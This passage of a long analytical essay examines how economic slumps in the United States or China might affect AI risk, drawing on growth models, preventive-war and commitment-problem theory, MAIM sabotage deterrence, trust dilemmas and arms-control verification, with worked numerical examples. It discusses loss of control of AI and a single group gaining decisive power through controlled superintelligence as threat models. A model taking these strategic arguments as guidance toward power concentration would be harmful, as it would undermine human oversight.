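These results depend on the assumption that growth speeds up every technology together, including protective ones, whereas Yudkowsky assumes that it does not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example close to his, in which safety measures improve over time at a rate that does not depend on how fast technology advances. In that example, the chance of survival is about 14% if technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^0.5, where t is time, and zero if it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5.

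The two models above also describe the danger of having a technology, but loss of control may come from creating one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of this. They find that a complete halt is safest for such risks, but that going faster or slower has an ambiguous effect. If each new system carries the same risk whenever someone builds it, speed makes no difference. If building several at once is riskier than building them one after another, as it may be when companies race, faster growth adds to the danger unless governments respond with enough extra caution.

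Another problem is that the yearly risk in the simulation does not start to fall until about 25 years from now. If dangerous AI is ten years away, most of the wealth that is supposed to pay for safety will arrive too late. Issa Rice raised a similar doubt in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, noting that the first version's graphs ran for hundreds of years, while people worried about AI usually think in terms of 20 to 100.

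For rival powers, the most doubtful assumption is that a single planner sets policy. Carl Shulman objected in the same discussion that countries will fund war and dangerous technology out of fear of conquest, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also allows that a lack of coordination could stop the risk from falling as expected. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds that people who expect extinction care less about the distant future, so a greater danger weakens the incentive to prevent it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse their conclusion, but they maintain it in a new version from December 2025, which says that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

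The models are a good argument against permanent stagnation, but a much weaker argument that growth over the next ten years will make AI safer. They do support the fear that a poorer society will be less willing to pay for caution.

### A slump in one country

Yudkowsky was thinking of growth in the whole developed world. When only one power weakens, its rival can undo the delay. In the earlier example, safety research needs twelve years and capability research needs ten. If the ten years apply to American firms, Chinese firms, which are seven months behind, would build a dangerous system after 10.6 years. If a slump slowed American firms by 30% but didn't affect Chinese firms, the first dangerous system would be Chinese and would arrive more than a year before the safety research was ready. Chinese firms would also have to slow by about 12% for the safety research to be ready in time. They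 might do so without a slump of their own, since ChinaTalk argues that they depend heavily on copying American models.

A slump that affected only China would not delay the first system, because American firms would still finish in ten years. Chinese firms would take about fifteen years instead of 10.6. Chinese weakness gives safety researchers more time only if China would otherwise have reached the dangerous stage first, or if American firms slow down when their rivals fall behind.

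One forum user, discussing China's recent downturn, thought China was unlikely to build human-level AI first in any case, because it has less computing power, its models trail the frontier, and its leaders do not seem eager to build such AI. A recession would make it slightly less likely. The Chinese government usually responds to a slump with large public works, and the user expected it to build dams and nuclear power stations rather than enormous data centres full of overpriced smuggled chips. That would slow Chinese AI for now, but the electricity, which Aschenbrenner counted among China's advantages, would still be available if China later obtained the chips.

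The same user expected the restraint to last only while AI looked optional. If the United States were visibly racing ahead and profiting from it, the Chinese government could take over private companies and put the country's resources into catching up, even in a recession. The user also thought a recession would make China more likely to blame foreigners and stir up conflict. A war would draw money away from AI, unless the government decided it needed AI to win.

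## The view that declining powers take dangerous risks

A weak economy may leave a country with less money for AI, but it may also make the country's leaders more reckless. Political scientists developed the argument about recklessness to explain wars, and several writers now apply it to AI.

### The preventive motive

A state that expects to be weaker later has an incentive to fight or sabotage now, which political scientists call the preventive motive. In *Preventive War*, Levy sums up the reasoning as "better now than later". A declining state fears that a stronger rival will keep demanding more from it, or will fight it later on terms that are worse for the declining state. The change in power matters more than the dispute between the two countries.

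A state launches a preventive attack because it fears it would do worse in a war years later, whereas it launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes its enemy is about to strike and wants to hit first. German generals had a preventive motive in 1914, as they were confident they could beat Russia alone but feared that by 1917 they might lose a war against Russia and France together.

Levy expects the motive for preventive attack to be stronger when the coming shift in power is large, permanent and fast. A fast shift leaves little time to find allies, rearm or negotiate a settlement, and leaders may take its speed as a sign of how far the rival will eventually pull ahead. The motive is also stronger when a rival is about to cross a military threshold, most clearly by acquiring nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007 for this kind of reason.

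Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* notes that relative decline is enough to create the motive for preventive war. The United States could therefore have this motive while its economy is still growing.

But Levy knows of no war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause, and some shifts in power have happened without war. Britain let the United States overtake it, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from getting nuclear weapons.

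### Why the two sides may fail to make a deal

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon explains why they may still fight, even if they agree about who is stronger and understand each other's aims perfectly. They face a commitment problem, because the rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise. Once it is stronger, it will have good reason to ask for more. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects its rival to invade.

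Suppose two states are disputing an oilfield that earns 1 a year. Each year's income counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous year's, so all future income is worth 10 today. The winner of a war would get all of it, and fighting would cost each side 0.5. A declining state with a 70% chance of winning can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 = 6.5 from fighting now.

If the declining state's chance of winning falls to 40% next year, fighting will then be worth only 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 to it, and the rising state will have no reason to offer more. Until then, the rising state can hand over at most this year's entire income. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15 to the declining state, less than the 6.5 it can expect from war now, so it fights. A permanent 70–30 split would have been better for both sides, giving the declining state 7 and the rising state 3, compared with 6.5 and 2.5 from war,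 but the rising state would not keep to that split once it was stronger.

If the declining state's chance slips only to 68%, fighting next year will be worth 6.3. Peace can then be worth as much as 1 + 0.9 × 6.3 = 6.67, which is more than 6.5, so a bargain exists.

The speed of decline matters more here than decline itself. A state that lost two percentage points a year would go from 70% to 40% in fifteen years without fighting ever becoming worthwhile, but it would fight if it lost the same thirty points in one year.

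Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus from peace, which is what is left of the prize after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. Powell also considers the most generous offer the rising state could credibly make, in which it keeps only what it could win in a war. In the example, this offer raises the value of peace from 4.15 to 5.05, which is still not enough to prevent war. But the declining state could then accept a one-year drop of almost fourteen points without fighting, instead of about four.

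Economic growth alone rarely shifts power this quickly. At the growth rates the IMF forecasts for 2026, China's share of combined US and Chinese output would rise by about half a percentage point in a year. In this model, if each country's chance of winning a conflict depended on its share of output, China's rise would be far too slow to make the United States fight. A large enough shift would require a sudden collapse in the United States or a sudden technological leap in China.

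Powell also argues that, even without a sudden shift, a government that has to pay for large armed forces every year to deter its rival might prefer one expensive attempt to remove the threat for good. Economic stagnation would make those yearly payments harder to afford.

### Who starts the trouble

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in his power transition theory that war is most likely when a challenger catches up with the leading state and dislikes the international order that the leader built. He expected the challenger to start the war because it wants more than that order gives it. Levy accepts that a rapid rise may make a challenger more willing to fight, but thinks a narrowing gap has a greater effect on the stronger state.

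Copeland, another political scientist, argues that shifts in power matter as well as how much power each state has. According to Levy, he also expects preventive war to be more tempting when two states are much stronger than the rest. A declining state then has fewer useful allies, and it has less to fear from a third country if fighting weakens it. This is roughly the situation in AI, where no third country comes close to the United States and China.

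Hal Brands and Michael Beckley worry most about a peaking power, a state whose long rise is ending and which expects to lose ground. Small Wars Journal's *Is China a Peaked Power?* (2026) draws on their book *Danger Zone* to argue that if China's leaders no longer expect to overtake the United States peacefully, they may try to take Taiwan or other territory while China is at its strongest. Russell Howard, the retired general who wrote the article, thinks American weakness makes this more likely, because the conflict with Iran has used up missiles that would take years to replace. Howard advocates an American counter-offensive against China, and his picture of a deeply isolated China fits poorly with Pew's finding that foreign opinion of the country has improved.

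If he is right about the missiles, both countries weakening at once would be dangerous, because China would have a reason to act soon and the United States would be less able to stop it. Someone who considered only the length of the American lead in AI would miss this danger if the two countries weakened equally.

A government in trouble may also provoke a foreign conflict to stay in power. In *Peak China?*, Agee describes three possible responses to a Chinese slowdown: reform, collapse and nationalist mobilisation against foreigners. He thinks collapse is unlikely but does not clearly rank the other two, calling reform "the more plausible path" and mobilisation "perhaps most likely".

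Powell shows how such a war could make sense for a country's rulers even if it hurt the country. Suppose the rulers keep 80% of the country's gains if they stay in power and 20% if they lose it. They have a 50% chance of staying in power after a compromise and a 90% chance after a victory. A compromise that gives the country 0.7 of a disputed prize is then worth 0.35 to the rulers. If the country instead fights a war that it has a 70% chance of winning and that destroys a tenth of the prize, its expected gain falls from 0.7 to 0.63, but the rulers' expected gain rises from 0.35 to about 0.47.

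Leaders may also judge risks badly when they are losing. Levy cites psychological evidence that people facing losses tend to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. For example, someone might prefer a 50% chance of losing $100 to a certain loss of $40, even though the gamble is worse on average. A leader who compares the present with a better past might gamble even during a slow decline, which Powell's rule suggests is fairly safe.

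| Theory | Who is most likely to act | What prompts them |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive motive | A state that expects to lose ground, especially a strong one | A large and fast shift in power |
| Power transition | A dissatisfied challenger | Approaching parity with the leader |
| Peaking power | A challenger whose rise is ending | A closing opportunity |
| Risk-taking under losses | Leaders on either side who feel they are losing | Comparison with a better past |

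The theories disagree most sharply about a Chinese slump. Under Organski's power transition theory, a slump would make war less likely by keeping China from reaching parity with the United States, while Brands and Beckley argue that it would make war more likely. An American decline looks dangerous under both power transition theory and the preventive motive, but Organski would expect China to act first, whereas the preventive motive suggests that the United States would.

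It can also be hard to tell which states are rising. In Fearon's and Powell's models, a rising state should keep the peace and wait. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) object that weak and rising states have gone to war, citing Germany and Japan in the Second World War. But Levy reports that Copeland sees Japan in 1941 as expecting to decline, because trade restrictions would cut it off from resources it badly needed. China is similarly hard to classify, because its output is still gaining on America's but foreign controls limit its access to advanced chips.

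### A rival near superintelligence

AI could cause a sudden shift in power, which ordinary economic growth does not. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI company Scale AI, make this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that superintelligence might give one state overwhelming weapons, such as a cyberweapon that could destroy a rival's critical infrastructure, and perhaps a complete monopoly on power. They warn that merely trying to build one could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes". They note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

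Suppose a state has an even chance of winning a war today but would have no chance once its rival had superintelligence. With the same prize and costs as before, fighting now is worth 4.5. Peace is worth at most 1, this year's income, because the state could not make its rival share anything afterwards. A state could face this choice even if its economy were larger and growing faster than its rival's.

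*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI. It estimates that a country that builds superintelligence alone is more than 50% likely to gain a decisive advantage over all others. Countries usually have some reason to keep their promises, because others can cut off trade or military cooperation if they don't. A country with a decisive advantage could ignore such penalties. Its rivals would rather accept a share of the new wealth than risk nuclear war, but they would have no reason to believe a promise to share it.

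This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal once the United States is clearly going to win. China would have to rely on an American promise of non-interference just as the United States was becoming strong enough to break it. Fearon suggests that a rising state could avoid an attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength early enough. In AI, this could mean sharing computing power before a breakthrough instead of promising to share the benefits afterwards.

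The LessWrong essay proposes building AI systems that would refuse to help their own country overpower others. It also suggests that better lie detection could let leaders show they meant to keep a treaty. More openness about AI might help too, because satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not what its AI can do. However, a government that learned how far ahead its rival was might become more frightened.

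The preventive motive could also lead a government to take risks with its own AI. In the earlier example, peace was worth 4.15 to a government in rapid decline. Suppose that government could give up peace to release an untested AI system with a 50% chance of winning the whole prize and a 50% chance of disaster. If its leaders thought disaster no worse than losing the prize, they would value the gamble at 5 and take it. If they were declining slowly, they would refuse it, because peace would be worth 6.67. A global catastrophe would be far worse than losing the prize, but a frightened government might still value the two equally.

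AI could also change which countries are in decline. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that power transition theory is well suited to studying AI because it already traces a country's power to its population, economy and political capacity, all of which AI may alter. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed and does not test the idea. AI might make up for China's shrinking workforce and restart its rise. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect economic power to depend increasingly on access to AI chips, and the United States has far more of them, so AI might instead deepen China's relative decline.

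### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that fear of a sudden shift could also keep the peace. If a state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals can threaten to sabotage the project by means ranging from covert interference to physical attacks on data centres. The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe rivals would feel threatened whether the state kept control of its AI or lost it. Because they consider sabotage relatively easy, they think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

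The threat would apply to whichever country was ahead. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter version of the argument, says the United States might threaten Chinese data centres if China were about to reach superintelligence first, and that China or Russia might threaten American ones in the same way. If the threat were credible, a country falling behind could protect itself without cutting corners to catch up. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear what would provoke each response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

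In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr doubts that countries can credibly threaten to strike each other's AI projects, as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) requires. He thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Nor would either know when to strike, because intelligence about a rival's progress is unreliable and there is no obvious point at which that progress becomes dangerous. He thinks each side would grow more paranoid about the other and might start a war by mistake. He adds that mutual assured destruction worked because neither side could escape retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to strike first.

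Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. It might transform some fields while barely affecting others, and many discoveries would take years to test and manufacture. If he is right, power would not shift enough in any single year to make war worthwhile under Powell's rule. But Amodei says AI has begun to speed up its own development, which makes a sudden shift harder to dismiss. Mazarr acknowledges that leaders might also act on a mistaken belief that such a shift was coming. He wrote that neither government seemed to see the contest this way, although Trump's later remarks about winning at AI suggest that Trump might.

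Mazarr instead proposes a plan he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI, keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind, and make its data centres and other vital systems harder to destroy. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. The United States can protect its data centres without trusting China, and doing so makes a first strike less useful. But protecting them and keeping up in AI both require money, so a badly weakened United States would struggle to carry out the plan.

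### Reasons a declining power might hold back

A declining state may be too weak to risk a war. Levy expects weak states to act on the preventive motive only rarely, because they have little chance of winning. In the earlier example, a state with a 10% chance of winning would get 0.5 from fighting. The rising state could give it 1 this year alone, so the declining state would choose peace however bad its future looked. Agee also thinks China's slowdown will limit its military spending as pensions and healthcare take more of the budget. A long slump may therefore be most dangerous early on, while the country is still strong.

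Politicians have a personal reason to delay war. Levy notes that leaders who start one suffer the political damage themselves, but can leave the harm caused by delay to their successors. This should matter most in democracies, where voters can remove a leader who loses a war.

Nuclear weapons are a stronger restraint. In the example where a state's chance of winning falls from 70% to 40%, the cost of war would have to rise from 0.5 to 6 before the state preferred peace. A nuclear war would cost far more than the entire prize, so the state would do better to give up the prize than fight. Levy cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who judged that the chance of preventive war had been "close to zero" for most of the nuclear age. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might weaken this restraint by finding hidden submarines or stopping incoming missiles. A state that expected this would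 have a reason to act while its own weapons still protected it.

A state risks much less by sabotaging a rival than by going to war, so nuclear weapons may do less to deter sabotage. But Levy warns that a limited strike can grow into a full war if the target hits back, and may not be worth that risk if the target can soon rebuild. A cyberattack that delayed a rival's training run by a few weeks would gain the attacker little.

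## Whether agreements need a dominant power or a balance of power

A government that fears a rival's AI could negotiate limits on it instead of sabotaging it. If such agreements need a dominant state to build and enforce them, American decline makes them less likely. If they need rivals of roughly equal strength, a decline that brought the United States level with China might make them more likely.

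### A dominant state that pays for order

The theory of hegemonic stability holds that international order depends on one dominant state, the hegemon, to pay for and enforce it. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger developed the idea in 1973 to explain the Great Depression. DeLong's *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony* says that Kindleberger blamed the Depression's depth and length on the lack of a country willing to keep its markets open and lend to others in a crisis. Britain had become too weak to do this, and the United States was strong enough but too inward-looking. The political scientist Robert Gilpin applied similar reasoning to security and expected order to weaken as the cost of dominance outgrew the dominant state's resources.

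The argument that agreements need a dominant power rests on the fact that countries benefit from order whether or not they help pay for it. Suppose a system of AI inspections costs 10 and brings the world benefits worth 40. A country that receives half of the benefits gains 20, so it will pay the whole cost if nobody else does. If ten countries instead gain 4 each, none of them will pay for the system alone, and each may wait for the others.

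*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an AI regime of this kind. The United States would lead a partnership of allied governments and companies that develops frontier AI, while chip restrictions continued to keep China from competing. Rivals could later use the partnership to monitor and inspect each other's work. No other country has enough control over advanced chips to organise this, so by Kindleberger's reasoning, American decline would leave no country able to lead the regime.

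Strength is not enough, however. The United States was already the stronger country in the 1930s but did not take on the job of leading. DeLong adds that a hegemon leads by consent and needs other countries to believe it will keep its word, and he thinks they no longer believe this of the United States. He also doubts that China will take over, because he sees no Chinese elite committed to the expense and self-discipline that leading requires. On this account, America's steep loss of diplomatic standing could prevent an AI regime even if its economy and AI companies stay strong.

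### Keohane's reply

The political scientist Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions can outlast the power that made them. He thought the United States could no longer act as a hegemon, but expected the order it had built, including the IMF, the World Bank and the United Nations, to continue. DeLong points out that American power then recovered and, in his view, did not fall below its 1970s level until 2016, so the survival of those institutions until then is weak evidence for Keohane's claim.

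China's more recent behaviour gives Keohane's reply some support. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) considers America's relative decline inevitable, but observes that China has so far defended many existing institutions while trying, with partial success, to create new ones. Keohane's reply is less reassuring about AI, because no established body has the power to limit frontier development. If Keohane is right, the United States has a reason to help build one while it is still strong.

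### Why dominance can prevent agreement

Amodei and Aschenbrenner expect China to accept limits once the American lead is large. The opposing argument is that a state has little reason to limit itself if it expects to win, and its rival will not sign an agreement that keeps it behind. On this view, rivals gain the most from restraint when they are nearly equal and can do each other serious harm.

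Suppose the United States and China are racing for a prize worth 10, and the race carries a 30% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If each has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 3.5 to each and an agreement to share the prize equally is worth 5, so both should sign. If the United States has a 90% chance of winning, racing is worth 6.3 to it, so it will reject equal terms.

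An unequal agreement could still work. If the United States received 7 and China 3, both would do better than they would by racing, which is worth only 0.7 to China. Dominance therefore rules out equal limits, but it doesn't remove the gain from avoiding a catastrophe. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) similarly argues that even officials who want nuclear superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible.

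The harder problem is getting China to accept. It would have to trust the United States not to demand more later, which is the commitment problem again. The two governments would also have to agree roughly on who was winning. If the United States put its chance of winning at 90% and China put its own at 60%, they would demand at least 6.3 and 4.2, which together exceed the whole prize. Parity does not prevent such optimism, since two equal rivals who each saw a 75% chance of winning would also demand too much.

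States sometimes use arms control to gain or keep an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage, disarmament and stability as purposes of negotiation, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued all three in its 1972 treaty on missile defences. Some American sceptics think their country is bad at using agreements to its advantage. The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) argues that Americans expect everyone to honour agreements that benefit both sides, and that this predictably hurts the United States.

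A balance between two powers can also be a form of shared dominance. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint control of world politics. The United States and China might have a similar interest in using AI agreements to contain challengers. Two parties can also reach and police an agreement more easily than twenty.

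### The Manhattan Trap

Another argument for restraint depends less on how strong the two sides are. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs behind a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. People who favour racing believe that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and will act to protect themselves. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts both beliefs for the sake of argument and identifies three dangers that follow from them.

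An AI race could lead to war, because China might attack an American project that was far ahead rather than wait to be overpowered. The United States could avoid this if China didn't realise what was at stake, but then it would have no rival to race against. It could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres, electricity use and movements of researchers would be hard to hide. China might also hold back if it expected to win the race itself, but that would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

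Another danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would require extremely fast progress, since rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene. They think this pace would give researchers little time to develop new safety methods.

Even an AI system that stayed under control could destroy American democracy. The few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as over China.

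The argument is weaker if no AI system could give one country a decisive advantage. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that the United States could build such a system soon enough. He notes that the country failed to impose its will on Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far stronger. But he thinks a race would still be dangerous. It could end in something like the Cold War nuclear stand-off, with AI in both countries' armed forces, and an AI system might cause a catastrophe even if it could not deliver a victory.

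### Two kinds of dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both held back than if both raced. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI pause between two rival powers and gives the payoffs below. The American payoff comes first in each pair.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
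|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **United States races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by holding back. The United States therefore races in both cases, and so does China.

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma instead, in which each side most wants both to hold back and races only if it expects the other to race. The next table uses their illustrative payoffs, arranged so that a state does worst when it alone holds back, as their argument requires.

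| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the United States should hold back if it expects China to, and race if it expects China to race. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it thinks China is more than about 11% likely to do the same. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 to each side, that threshold would rise to 50%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the worse a race would be, the less reliable verification has to be.

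The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma differ in whether a country would want to race alone. In Gan's model, a country that races alone has a 20% chance of catastrophe. If it survives, it gets 1 for surviving and 4 for controlling the technology. It loses 0.8 for development whether or not it survives, so racing alone is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, compared with the 2.5 that each side gets from mutual restraint. If the chance of catastrophe were above 34%, racing alone would be worth less than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so the threshold is only illustrative. But two people who agree about everything else can still disagree about which game countries are in, because one of them thinks catastrophe is more likely.

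The two governments may disagree in the same way. If American leaders put the risk at 20% and Chinese leaders put it at 40%, the United States will race, and China will race to avoid being left behind. Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation therefore works only if both governments understand the danger. Trump's remarks about winning at AI suggest that he does not see it as Katzke and Futerman do.

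Diplomatic standing also matters more in a trust dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, where a country races even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. In a trust dilemma, a government that stopped believing its rival's promises might start a race that neither side wanted. American economic decline would not necessarily have this effect, but a reputation for breaking agreements could.

A major power's strength may still help to start talks. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of Katzke and Futerman's paper, argues against racing but says that the United States must be strong enough to force China to negotiate.

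### Why arms control is rare

Even governments that want an agreement may be unable to monitor it safely. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive. Fear of cheating is only part of the answer, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. But inspectors checking a base for banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it.

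An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state is tempted to attack. Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 10. Without a deal, the inspecting state can expect 4.5 and the inspected state 2.5. The inspected state could secretly build a weapon that would bring it 9 if undetected, but only 2.5 if caught.

If the inspector has a 30% chance of catching the second state cheating, cheating is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 7.05 to that state. It will comply only if the deal gives it at least that much, which leaves the inspector with less than 3. The inspector refuses, because attacking is worth 4.5. If inspections raise the chance of detection to 60%, cheating is worth only 5.1. The inspector can then keep up to 4.9, so a deal is possible. But if the same inspections reveal weaknesses that raise the value of an attack to 5.2, the inspector will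 prefer to attack, and the deal fails again.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three different settings. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections to keep Germany militarily inferior. The most successful arms limits of that period covered only large warships, which governments could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory.

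### How a shift in power changes monitoring

These cases suggest that decline makes a state want more openness from its rival while offering less itself. Britain had more weaknesses to hide as it declined, and France needed more certainty about a neighbour that might overtake it. In the example, inspections became too dangerous once they raised the value of an attack above 4.9. A state with fragile defences would reach that point sooner than one that could survive an attack, so a badly weakened country might have to refuse inspections it could have accepted when it was strong.

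Parity also leaves less time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, the leader starts six months ahead, and the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If both sides agree to pause and the follower cheats, it needs twelve months to catch up, since there is less to copy as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

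In Gan's example, an agreement works only if a country has at least 6.9 months to respond, because the monitoring needed for a shorter period would cost more than the agreement is worth. The original follower meets this condition at the start, but the follower with equal computing power does not. Even with the original follower, the agreement works for only about 19 months, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause and could use them to cheat faster. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling the cost would make it impossible from the start.

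These results depend on the invented payoffs and on monitoring being expensive. Coe and Vaynman think inspectors cost little compared with an arms race, and that the real drawback of monitoring is the danger of exposure, which Gan leaves out. If they are right, near-equal rivals could afford more inspectors, but the extra inspections might reveal too much. Parity may therefore make governments more willing to sign an agreement while making the agreement harder to keep.

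*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that AI makes arms control harder because software is intangible, changes quickly and often has both civilian and military uses. Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but are more hopeful about superintelligence. They expect that a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and that inspections would reveal little about existing forces if governments kept the project separate from military systems. This separation may be hard to achieve, because companies now train frontier models for ordinary customers in the same kind of data centre. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests cryptographic methods that could confirm specific facts about what a computer has done without revealing the rest.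 If these methods proved reliable, they would ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy for both strong and weak countries.

### White on accepting China as an equal

Hugh White, an Australian strategist, thinks the United States has already lost its dominance in Asia and should accept China as an equal. In *Hugh White on why Trump is abandoning US hegemony*, an interview from May 2025, he says that America would have won a war with China in a week in 1996, but that China has since built the forces to keep America out of the western Pacific. China would fight close to home, where it could concentrate its forces, and it cares more about the result. It would only have to stop American ships and aircraft from approaching, which is easier than sending them across an ocean. According to the interview's introduction, containing China and defending Taiwan would require the United States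 to raise military spending from 3.5% of its output to 8%.

White doesn't welcome this. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an order led by the United States was probably the best the world could have. He thinks the choice now is between sharing power and an escalating rivalry among nuclear-armed states. His model is the Concert of Europe, the arrangement after the Napoleonic Wars in which five great powers accepted one another and agreed that none would try to dominate. He admits that a modern version would probably leave Taiwan subordinate to China and Ukraine subordinate to Russia, and lead countries such as Japan to acquire nuclear weapons.

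White also doubts that AI would restore American dominance. He recalls that experts in the 1990s wrongly expected information technology to transform warfare, and he thinks China would have strong options for acting before an American breakthrough. Applied to AI, his argument suggests that each country should promise not to use it to dominate the other. This would address China's fear of permanent inferiority, but it would be hard to combine with chip controls meant to keep China behind. A broken promise would also be harder to detect than the growth of armies, which the great powers of the nineteenth century could watch, because a government could break it inside a data centre.

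80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach* summarises the view of Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Joe Biden, that competition with China is a "chronic condition" that no grand bargain can end. He favours competing hard while keeping enough safeguards to prevent a war. Under this approach, the US and China could still make narrow agreements on AI without first settling who leads in Asia.

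White's case for equality also fits the military balance near China better than it fits AI, where the United States still leads. He says Trump accepts other great powers as equals more readily than any previous president. But Trump wants to win the AI race, so a president may be willing to share power in Asia without accepting equality in AI.

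## How far national economic strength sets the pace of AI

The arguments about leads, delays and dangerous decline mostly assume that a country's fortunes affect how quickly its companies develop AI. Another view is that national fortunes matter little, because a few companies and their investors decide how much to spend, and presenting AI development as a race with China helps them avoid regulation. If this is right, the United States could decline for years without slowing frontier AI development much.

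### Companies, investors and the story of a race

The scale of private spending is the best evidence for this view. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five American technology companies were set to spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. The US government spends far less on AI.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies have used fear of China to get what they want from government. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge secret project to build human-level AI, and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.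 In its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times and cites it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

Transformer shows that companies told this story often and that much of the policy they wanted followed. It doesn't show that they would have built fewer data centres without the story, since they also expected to make money. Anthropic uses the story to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia uses it to argue for selling more chips abroad. The story probably affects the pace of AI mainly through regulation, but even that effect is hard to isolate, because the main reason California's governor gave for vetoing the 2024 bill was that it singled out the largest models rather than the riskiest uses.

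By early December 2026, AI shares had fallen sharply and data centres had become a core issue for many voters, but industry leaders still described AI as a national race. Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that a halt is "both infeasible and undesirable" because the United States has to stay ahead of China, though he also wants to slow down. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told Congress that America must win.

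National standing can still affect the pace of AI through regulation, though not in the way budgets would suggest. If governments regulate less when a race is close, as Anthropic argues, a relative American decline could speed AI up, and a visible Chinese slump could make regulation easier.

### What frontier AI needs from a country

Developers need capital, chips, electricity and skilled people, and national strength affects each of these differently.

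| Input | What a country contributes | Main limit in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
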